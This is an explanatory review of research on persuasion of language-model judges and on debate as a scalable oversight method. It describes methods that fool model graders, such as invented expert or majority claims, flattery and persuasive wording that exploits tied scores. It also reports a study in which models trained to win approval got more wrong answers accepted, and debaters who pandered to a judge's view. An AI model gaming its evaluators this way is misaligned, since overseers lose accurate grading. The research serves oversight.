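Another model sorted the replies by whether they appealed to reason, emotion or credibility, such as expertise, personal experience or an authority. Replies that relied on emotion alone had persuaded people 42% of the time but persuaded models only 24% of the time. Replies that combined all three appeals persuaded people 57% of the time and models 66%. Chen and colleagues conclude that models give too little weight to emotion and too much to credibility, compared with people. The evidence on emotion is thin, because only about 60 replies relied on it alone. The result for all three appeals comes from about 900 replies, but it doesn't separate the effect of credibility from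 that of the other two. The few replies that appealed to credibility alone persuaded people and models about equally often.

Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade models. Definite wording such as "certainly" helped slightly with people but had no clear effect on models. Longer replies and replies with links were more persuasive to both. Formatting, such as bullet points, had almost identical estimated effects on people and models, although the paper describes models as more responsive to it. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, whose estimate pooled judgements from all eight.

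These rates depend on the role the models played. They judged far fewer replies persuasive when asked to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers. For every combination of appeals that included reason, the rate fell by about 24 to 26 percentage points.

All of the replies came from a collection assembled in 2016, before people could use modern language models to write them, so the experiment cannot show whether models favour AI-written arguments. It does suggest how models might favour them without responding to authorship itself. Models responded better to replies that closely matched the post's wording, and *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that AI-written passages matched the question's wording more closely. If AI-written arguments generally match the wording of what they respond to, they would be more persuasive to models than to people.

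Human-written messages can change the positions models express. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues (2025) had people debate controversial topics with chatbots that had been assigned opinions, and the chatbots' stated positions moved substantially towards the people's. The experiment had no AI-written messages for comparison, so it does not show whether a model's messages would have moved the chatbots further. Some of the movement may also have been sycophancy.

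### A preference for better text is not a bias

AI-written and human-written arguments usually differ in length, polish, structure, confidence and quality. Whether a judge should respond to these differences depends on its task. Clear prose matters when the judge is grading an essay, but not when it is deciding whether a drug works. Length matters if the extra sentences give more reasons, and confidence matters if the author is usually right when confident. If a judge sides with an AI-written argument because it cites a decisive fact that the human author left out, it has judged correctly. Bias is the preference that remains when the arguments are equally good by the standards of the task.

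In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 152 speeches on controversial topics and compared them with 152 speeches by expert human debaters. Five model judges, including some from companies other than OpenAI, all gave GPT-4.1's speeches higher average ratings. But the human speeches were transcripts of spoken debate, so they may seem less polished than text written to be read. The study also had no human ratings of GPT-4.1's speeches, so it doesn't show whether people would have preferred them too.

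The same work provides evidence that judges don't simply prefer text because an AI wrote it. On a scale from 1 to 5, Qwen-72B gave the human speeches an average of about 4 and speeches by the much older GPT-2 about 1.5. Human raters scored the GPT-2 speeches almost two points higher than Qwen-72B did. A judge that favoured all AI-written text should have scored them higher than people did, so the preference for recent AI writing depends on some quality that GPT-2's speeches lacked.

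Ratings do not measure persuasion either. A judge can rate a speech highly and still reject its conclusion, and a clumsy remark can change its answer.

Researchers have compared human and AI persuaders more directly in studies with human readers. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9% with paid human persuaders. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined seven studies, mostly of older models, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* and found no significant overall difference between human and AI persuaders.

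### The experiment that would answer the question

None of these experiments measures whether a model changes its verdict more often because a model, rather than a person, wrote the argument. A direct test could follow the procedure of *Who Flips?* but have both people and models write arguments for the same wrong answer, with the same information and word limit. The people would need a reward for success, since half-hearted human arguments would make the models look more persuasive than they are.

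The researchers would also vary what the target is told about the author, independently of who wrote the argument. The flip rates in this table are invented to show how the effect of the stated author can be separated from the effect of the actual author.

| | Labelled as human-written | Labelled as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 30% | 36% |
| Written by a model | 40% | 46% |

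Here, AI authorship raises the flip rate by 10 percentage points whichever label the argument carries, and the AI label raises it by 6 points whoever wrote the argument. Running the test without labels would show what happens in ordinary use. The label is worth testing separately because targets in *Who Flips?* yielded more often when told that an argument was their own. Żatuchin's review also mentions an experiment by Chae and colleagues (2026) in which an answer's score changed merely because the answer was labelled as the judge's own.

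Including arguments written by the target model itself would test for self-preference. The target should also be given arguments for the right answer to questions it first got wrong. If AI-written arguments shifted its answers more than human-written ones did, both toward and away from the right answer, the target would be more receptive to AI-written arguments in general. If they produced more corrections but no more errors, they would be better evidence.

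A 10-point difference between authors could still come from style. Researchers could check this by rewriting all the arguments in a common style and testing them again. Żatuchin reports that this reduced self-preference by a third to a half in an experiment on grading, *Beyond the Surface* (2025). But a model that rewrites a person's argument becomes its co-author. Human editors could do the rewriting instead, at greater expense, and independent raters would have to check that the rewrites kept the original reasons.

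The number of writers matters more than the number of trials, because one gifted person or one unusually persuasive model could produce the whole difference. In Żatuchin's calculations for a similar design, five models acting as both writers and selectors would give only an 85% chance of detecting a five-point self-preference, even with 3,000 trials per pairing. Eight models would give about the same chance with 200 trials per pairing.

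## Does persuasive wording make a model judge pass wrong answers?

A person or model writing an answer can surround it with persuasive wording. The effect on a judge is hard to test in open-ended work, because clear and confident prose may be part of what makes the work good. Mathematics allows a cleaner test, because a solution with an arithmetic mistake stays wrong whatever wording surrounds it. A judge that raises the solution's score when only that wording changes has made an error.

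Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, tested this on six sets of problems, ranging from elementary arithmetic to college-level mathematics. They took up to 100 problems from each set and had GPT-4o write wrong solutions with mistakes in calculation, logic or notation. Human reviewers checked that each solution followed a coherent line of reasoning. Fourteen model judges then scored the solutions from 0 to 5, with and without added persuasive language.

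The researchers used seven techniques. Three were claims that most people agreed with the solution, that an expert had approved it, and that the judge had favoured similar work before. The other four were flattering the judge, asking for fair treatment in return for the author's effort, appealing for sympathy, and suggesting that approval suited the judge's role as a logical model. None added any mathematics, and the claims about experts and majorities were invented, so the experiment tests a mixture of deception and social pressure rather than argument.

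### How much did the scores rise?

Each judge faced 42 combinations of technique and problem set. The table shows ten of the fourteen judges. The last column averages the published changes over all 42 combinations, including those where the score fell.

| Judge | Combinations with a higher score | Largest rise (%) | Average change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 4.2 | −0.7 |
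| Llama-3.3-70B | 20 | 3.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23 | 3.0 | +0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25 | 4.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 30 | 5.4 | +1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40 | 3.4 | +1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 34 | 8.0 | +2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37 | 10.0 | +3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37 | 52.9 | +5.2 |

Hwang and colleagues call GPT-4o the most robust judge, with scores up to 4.2% higher under persuasion. The largest rise was from an average of 3.16 to 3.30 on one problem set. Its score fell in two thirds of the combinations tested. A claim that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's score on all six problem sets, by between 2.6% and 6.5%. GPT-4o mini was slightly more robust than GPT-4o by every measure in the table.

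The researchers conclude that all fourteen judges are vulnerable, but they count any rise in score as a successful attack. They also average the rise over only the successful cases, which leaves out those where persuasion backfired. The average changes suggest that several judges were not vulnerable in general, although particular techniques worked on them. Asking for fair treatment in return for effort raised the scores GPT-4o gave on five of the six problem sets, and appealing to its past verdicts raised them on four.

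Hwang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are not much safer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini fit that conclusion, but the average effect on the three Qwen2.5 judges in the table fell as model size increased. Llama-3.2-1B's two largest rises, 52.9% and 43.4%, both came from the smallest problem set, which had only 40 problems. Its other rises were all below 9%.

The judges scored wrong solutions generously even without persuasion. GPT-4o's average scores for them ranged from 2.58 to 3.29 out of 5, and GPT-3.5's from 3.88 to 4.40. The instructions asked for a single score covering correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, so a clearly written wrong solution could earn substantial credit. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 raised the average score by at least 0.8 points on every problem set, about six times as much as the most effective persuasion technique raised GPT-4o's average. The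 experiment had no pass mark, so it does not show how many wrong solutions would have passed.

The experiment also lacked two useful controls. The researchers did not add a neutral sentence of similar length, so some of the changes may come from extra text of any kind. They also scored only wrong solutions, so the experiment cannot show whether persuasion would raise the scores of correct solutions as much.

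### Comparing two solutions, and warning the judge

A judge that compares two solutions might be harder to sway, because it can check one against the other. Hwang and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-14B on 100 problems, adding persuasive language to one solution in each pair and showing the pair in both orders. The win rate of that solution was 36% without the persuasive language and at most 42% with it. Appeals to sympathy slightly lowered the rate.

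The 42% came from the appeal to past verdicts. The other solution's win rate barely moved, going from 41% to 40.5%, while the share of ties fell from 23% to 17.5%. The appeal therefore seems to have worked mainly by breaking ties rather than by overturning clear preferences. With only 100 problems, some of the increase could be chance.

Combining two techniques had a larger effect than using one. The most effective pair raised Qwen2.5-14B's scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the problem set, while no single technique raised them by more than 3.4%.

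Telling the same judge to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the solution helped little. It weakened some techniques, including the appeals to past verdicts and to sympathy, but not the appeals to the judge's role or to the author's effort. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to make matters worse, because the judge worked the persuasive language into its justification. These tests used one judge and one problem set, so they do not rule out better results with stronger models.

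### A plausible explanation is enough

The sentences in that experiment had nothing to do with the problem, but a wrong answer usually comes with an explanation that is about the problem. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such explanations make judges accept more wrong answers. The questions were about images, such as medical scans and charts. Fourteen judges saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied the explanation.

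| Text with the answer | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57.6 | 76.7 |
| Ordinary justification | 70.3 | 87.4 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 71.4 | 88.3 |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 70.1 | 87.4 |

An ordinary justification raised the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers judged correct) by 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive argument raised it by 12.5. The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, and those with more rhetoric were no more effective than those with less.

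Explanations also made the judges accept more right answers. To find out whether the judges had become more lenient or worse at telling right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory, a method for separating these effects:

discrimination = z(W) − z(R)

leniency threshold = ½ [ z(W) + z(R) ]

Here W and R are the shares of wrong and right answers that the judge rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A lower threshold means a more lenient judge. Without explanations, the average judge rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones, giving a discrimination of 0.54 and a threshold of −0.46. With ordinary justifications, it rejected 29.7% and 12.6%, giving a discrimination of 0.61 and a threshold of −0.84. The judges' ability to discriminate barely changed, but they became much more willing to accept answers, whether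 right or wrong.

Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the extra right answers nearly cancelled out the extra wrong ones. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss the change.

Judges were slightly less willing to accept an answer when it came with generic text in the form of an explanation, and much less willing when it came with an explanation written for a different question. The effect therefore seems to depend on reasons that support the particular answer. Those reasons included claims about the image, so the result reflects the content of the explanations as well as their wording. It suggests that a persuader gains more from a plausible reason than from flattery or appeals to authority.

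Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when explanations came with them, although Luna rejected fewer on a second set of questions. The other judges became more lenient, and knowing the answer did not fully protect them. On easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive arguments still lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

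Instructions helped more here than in the mathematics experiment, but not reliably. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points but lowered another model's by one point.

### A plain truth against a forceful falsehood

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) had a judge choose between two answers to questions about common misconceptions. One answer explained the truth in neutral language, and the other defended a falsehood forcefully and emotionally, within the same word limit. Neither side could reply to the other. The researchers tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, and each model judged answers it had written itself.

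They call the share of questions on which the judge picks the falsehood the persuasion override rate. It treats a hesitant mistake and a confident one alike, so they also calculate a version weighted by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = Σ (confidence in wrong verdicts) / Σ (confidence in all verdicts)

A judge's confidence is its self-rated certainty, on a scale from 1 to 5, divided by 5 and multiplied by the probability it assigns to its preferred answer when it has to name one of the two. A judge that rates its certainty at 4 and gives its answer a probability of 0.92 has a confidence of 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

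The following five verdicts are invented.

| Judge's choice | Own rating ÷ 5 | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Truth | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Truth | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Falsehood | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Falsehood | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The judge picked the falsehood in two of five cases, so the ordinary override rate is 40%. The weighted rate is (0.95 + 0.64) / 3.15, or about 50%. If the judge had instead made its two mistakes in the cases where its confidence was 0.42 and 0.24, the ordinary rate would still be 40%, but the weighted rate would be 21%.

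The weighting shows whether a judge is more or less sure of its mistakes than of its correct verdicts. This matters if people review only the verdicts the judge is unsure of, because they would miss its confident mistakes. But the weighted rate does not show how confident the judge is overall. If one judge had a confidence of 0.9 in every verdict and another had 0.3, each judge's weighted rate would equal its ordinary rate. The weighted rate is therefore most informative alongside the ordinary rate and the average confidence.

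Most models had their lowest weighted rates when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers lack the detail a judge needs and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Phi-4, one of the two largest models, stayed fairly confident even when it was wrong.

The forceful answer was always false and the plain one always true, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of forceful wording. The false answers were also misconceptions that a model might accept however they were worded. Adding plainly worded false answers and forcefully worded true ones would separate the effect of wording from that of content.

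### Length, position and overconfidence

A persuader can also benefit from a judge's biases without trying to. These include the shared preference for AI-written text and preferences for longer answers or answers in a particular position.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed judges each pair in both orders and measured position bias as the distance from an even split:

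position bias = | P(first answer wins) − 0.5 |

Across 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small model Qwen3-8B, which therefore chose its favoured position about 69% of the time rather than 50%. Qwen3-8B was also extremely consistent when it judged the same pairs again, so consistency alone is poor evidence that a judge is fair.

Newer judges seem largely free of this bias. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) counted how many verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the answers, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. The difference was 37 and 21 verdicts in 100 for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 in 100 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

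The evidence on length is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but caution that they used only one set of judging instructions. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges preferred answers with added filler, while Claude preferred the shorter ones and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, all five judges from 2026 tended to choose the better answer less often when it was padded. Writing at length may therefore make a persuader less likely to convince these judges.

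The same five judges also often turned against a better answer when the researchers added an invented citation to it. This may be sound judgement, since some of the citations were implausible. Emotional wording influenced the newer judges as much as the older ones, but the model that the researchers used to rewrite the answers in an emotional tone may also have made them less clear.

Some developers may replace these judges with cheaper models that return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict, which can bring back old weaknesses. Lukassen and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B and two such models built on it. When the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 more verdicts per 100 than at baseline, and the two cheaper models changed 26 and 27 more.

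Overconfidence does not favour either answer, but it makes a persuader's success harder to notice. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked fourteen judges to choose between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one and to state their confidence. They grouped the verdicts by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

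calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. If a judge states 90% confidence in each of ten verdicts and gets six right, that group has a gap of 30 percentage points. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 39 points. Models trained to reason did better. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was right 76.9% of the time and had an error of 12 points. A rule that sends only uncertain verdicts to a person would miss many of GPT-4o's mistakes.

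### When a few points matter

Smith and colleagues found that every model they tested persuaded reviewing agents to switch from rejection to approval.

GPT-4o's largest average rise was 0.14 points on a five-point scale, which is probably less than the difference between two reasonable graders' scores. A rise that small hardly matters for a single grade, but some solutions may have gained more than the average. For example, just over a quarter could have gained half a point while the rest kept their score.

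The same rise matters more when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, because only the order of the scores counts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this with GPT-5 as the judge and four candidate answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores had a moderate correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but much of this came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general. The benefit of using the judge to select an answer was:

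recovery = (quality of judge's pick − quality of random pick) / (quality of best answer − quality of random pick)

The judge recovered only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought, partly because it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time.

A persuader can exploit these ties. In an example from Landesberg, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives them all the same score and the developer picks at random, the expected quality is about 0.74. If persuasive wording then raised only the worst answer's score, even by the smallest possible step, the developer would pick that answer every time, and the quality would fall to 0.68. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the judge to compare them directly lowered the tie rate from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But the experiment with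 Qwen2.5-14B suggests that persuasion can also sway a judge that compares answers directly.

Training repeats this selection many times, so even a small gain per answer can add up. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that training a model to win judges' approval led the judges to accept far more of its wrong answers without changing its true accuracy.

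## Why might two models arguing against each other protect a judge?

A judge that hears only one adviser can become less accurate as the adviser becomes more persuasive. Suppose an adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice. When the advice is wrong, the judge is correct only if it rejects it, so:

accuracy = ½ × 0.90 + ½ × (1 − 0.40) = 75%

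Now suppose a more persuasive adviser gets the judge to accept 97% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice. Accuracy falls to ½ × 0.97 + ½ × 0.30 = 63.5%. The judge already accepted nearly all of the right advice, so acceptance of the wrong advice had further to rise. When the adviser is wrong half the time, accuracy is 50% plus half the gap between the two acceptance rates, and here the gap shrank from 50 points to 27.

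Most of this loss comes from leniency. On the signal detection measures that Cai and colleagues used, the judge's discrimination falls only from 1.53 to 1.36, while its leniency threshold drops from −0.51 to −1.20. A judge that has to choose between two opposing arguments cannot accept both, so general leniency does not reduce its accuracy. If it picked whichever argument impressed it more, and its impressions of the two were independent, its accuracy under the same theory would be about 86% with the less persuasive advisers and 83% with the more persuasive ones. Hearing both sides could therefore help even if neither side answered the other. Debate is meant to help further by having an opponent expose the flaw in a wrong argument.

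### The argument for debate

The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A judge then picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, so neither has to defend a false answer.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters arguing about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objections instead of listing everything relevant to the choice. A debater loses by leaving a single flaw unanswered or by switching to a new answer halfway through.

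The argument assumes that an opponent as capable as the speaker can find the flaw in a false argument and point to it. It also assumes that refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one, because the liar has to keep inventing claims that fit everything the judge can check. If both are true, agents trained to win will learn to be honest, since a dishonest agent would keep losing to an opponent who exposes its lies. In game theory terms, the hope is that both agents tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues present this as a hypothesis to test.

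Counting prime numbers shows how the process could work. Suppose Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She also has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 95 for the numbers below 500, she has to claim 74 for the rest, where there are only 73. Bob points to the upper half, Alice divides it again, and after about ten steps she is claiming that a single number is prime when it isn't. The judge only has to add a few figures and check whether that number is prime.

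Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe what debate adds. Let H be a judge that can check a statement in a reasonable time, q the question, x an argument and y a reply:

- judge alone: H(q)
- one adviser: there is an x for which H(q, x) is true
- adviser and opponent: there is an x for which H(q, x, y) is true whatever y the opponent chooses

Each further turn lets the judge settle a wider range of questions. With enough turns, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving them would take an enormous amount of time. This result assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge is always right about the final statement.

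Their first experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. It saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit, and when those pixels were chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. That share fell to 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong digit. Neither player could lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested only whether a liar could mislead the judge by choosing which true evidence to show.

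### True statements can still mislead

Whether an opponent can expose the flaw depends on how much time the debate allows. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, studied this in a simplified model where the world is a list of features and each debater reveals N of them, one per turn. The judge updates its beliefs correctly on each feature but ignores the fact that the debaters selected it. Everything the debaters reveal is true, so, as in the paragraph about Mercury, they can deceive the judge only through what they select.

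If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal all of them, so the honest debater wins. If it depends on one more, the judge's error can be as large as possible. Suppose a machine passed all eleven of its safety tests, and two models debate whether it did, with ten turns each. The honest debater reveals ten of the passes, and its opponent spends its turns on irrelevant facts. A judge that believes machines nearly always fail any given test will still conclude that this one probably failed the eleventh.

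A debater can also waste the other side's turns. If it reveals an unlikely problem, such as a valve fitted backwards, the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal an equally unlikely remedy, such as a pipe that runs the opposite way. Some objections take several turns to answer. On other questions, each new fact reverses the judge's view, so whoever speaks last wins. Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by swapping the order of the speakers. If the outcome changes much, the debate is probably not leading the judge to the truth.

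Debate does better in their model when the arguments are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of buying a car. The judge's belief, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that the claim is true), is then a sum:

final belief = initial belief + strongest N arguments for − strongest N arguments against

The remaining error comes only from evidence the debaters had no time to present, and it may be small because they use their strongest arguments.

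### Flaws that nobody can locate

The debaters in that model know everything relevant. A harder problem arises when both debaters know that an argument is wrong but neither can find the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report encountering this problem in debates between people, many of them about physics problems. Dishonest debaters could often build long arguments in which every step looked plausible and the error was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments.

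Factoring illustrates this. Let n be the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can show that n is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that n is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it would have to find a factor of n to say which, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. In the debate about primes below 1,000, by contrast, Bob could count the primes in each half.

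The judge can't solve this by checking steps at random. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one error, checking ten steps finds the error 1% of the time. The judge also can't simply believe a debater who insists that there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest debater could say the same about a long but correct argument. Barnes and Christiano concede that the factoring argument would look suspicious to a judge. They found no such sign in the physics arguments, since the honest ones were also long and depended on many steps. They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to check or would still hold despite a few errors. Their evidence comes from skilled people debating a small set of problems, so it shows that the tactic exists but not how often models would discover it.

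The original theory avoided the problem by assuming that debaters had practically unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a realistic amount of computation. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge, which loses much of the brevity that made debate attractive.

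### Betting on the weak step

A later proposal lets the opponent win without finding the error. In the prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice, the prover, gives an answer and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only states how probable each subclaim is and how their errors are linked. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a human judge. In this last round, her reward is:

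reward = s × (v − p)

Here p is Bob's probability, v is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 if not, and s is +1 if Alice called the probability too low and −1 if she called it too high. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's. In earlier rounds, she can also win by showing that his probability for a claim is inconsistent with his probabilities for its parts.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither she nor her opponent, Bob, knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. If Alice picks one and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so her average reward is zero. Bob can also say that exactly one subclaim is false, which means the whole argument is certainly wrong even though each subclaim is probably true. If all ten subclaims were true and Alice knew it, she could say any of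 his figures was too low and gain 0.1 every time.

This method penalises some correct arguments as well. An honest Alice is sure to win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

Here ε is the highest probability that any one subclaim is wrong, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. In a chain of ten steps that must all be true, a 10% chance of error in each step can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion is wrong, so ρ is 10. An argument that most studies support a drug is more stable. If two thirds support it, a quarter of those supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. When an argument is unstable, the protocol errs on the side of rejecting it.

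Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice with a stable argument earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of levels in the argument, and that Bob can limit an Alice who always answers wrongly to almost no reward. (An earlier version of the proof used a faulty definition of stability, which they have since corrected.) With a ρ of 10 and three levels, the honest reward could be as low as 1/10,000. A single bet in the last round can win or lose up to 1, so a reward that small might be hard to detect during training. The proof's limit on Bob's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims.

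The proof also assumes the judge's final verdict is correct. The protocol reduces what the judge has to decide, but it offers no protection if a debater can persuade the judge that a simple true claim is false.

### Is a lie harder to defend?

Irving and colleagues themselves worried that a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be hard to beat, because people tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They also worried that a judge might forgive a misleading point if the same debater had made another, more moving one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studies the problem using debates in which the facts of a speech stay fixed and only the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion varies.

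Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. They point out that lying means defending something one believes to be false, whereas most experiments only assign a debater the wrong answer. They asked four models for their views on moral dilemmas and other contested questions, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. The models then argued both sides of these questions with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All four won more often when they defended the view they had expressed earlier.

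This gives some support to the premise that lies are harder to sustain, but a model that sincerely held a false belief would have the same advantage as one whose belief was true. Sincerity therefore favours the truth only where the debaters' beliefs are accurate. The questions had no agreed answers, so the experiment could not measure whether the judge was right.

The advantage may not come from sincerity either. In debates where both sides spoke at once, the judge chose the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were arguing. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge's prior views played a substantial part. If the debaters shared those views, they would win more often when arguing for them, however well they argued. Consistent with this explanation, when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated the ones that went against the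 model's own view as clearer and more relevant.

The experiment also gives reason to doubt that agents who can choose their answers will choose honestly. When the researchers described a judge who leaned towards the opposite view, the models often defended the judge's position instead of their own. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models, which is the warning sign that Kovařík and Carey describe.

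### Early experiments with a hidden text

To test debate, researchers need debaters who know more than the judge. The early experiments created this gap by hiding a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people debated difficult questions about short stories, and the human judges could read only the quotes that debaters chose to show them. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. When copies of GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate did not make judges more accurate than consultancy did.

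Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. Either two models argued for opposite answers over three rounds, or a single model, the consultant, defended an answer that was wrong half the time. Both formats had the same total word limit. The strongest versions of these models wrote sixteen drafts of each argument and used the one rated most persuasive by a separate model that had not read the story.

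| Help for the judge | Model judge correct (%) | Human judges correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| Consultancy | 54 | 78 |
| Debate | 76 | 88 |

With an adviser that is wrong half the time, the model judge's 54% accuracy means that it accepted correct advice only eight percentage points more often than wrong advice.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the models were, measuring this by how often they won, without using the correct answers. More persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, as in the opening example, but more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. This was because the extra persuasiveness helped models more when they were defending the right answer. The result is the most direct early support for the hope that training models to win debates would favour the truth. The pattern also appeared with judges whose preferences had not been used to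 choose the drafts.

However, the debaters may have been unusually bad at arguing for wrong answers because their developers had already trained them to be honest. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for deceptive models. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the honest debater had argued badly, usually by picking poor quotes.

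The hidden text also makes the gains hard to interpret. A judge that knows nothing about a story can only guess, so any relevant passage will help it. Part of the rise from 48% to 76% comes from the quotes themselves, not from the contest between debaters. A model judge that could read the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate conveyed only part of what the text contained. Comparing debate with consultancy is fairer because consultants could quote too, but a consultant quotes only passages that support one answer.

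The judge could also rely on the quotes, because a tool marked each one that matched the story word for word and the judge was instructed to trust only those. Khan and colleagues expect that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge couldn't tell. Many real disputes, such as whether a proof is valid or a design is safe, have no text that settles them so easily.

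### When the judge sees the same material

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps when the judge can see everything the debaters see. It used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six, which covered areas such as mathematics, logic, science and images, hid nothing from the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of varying strength judged.

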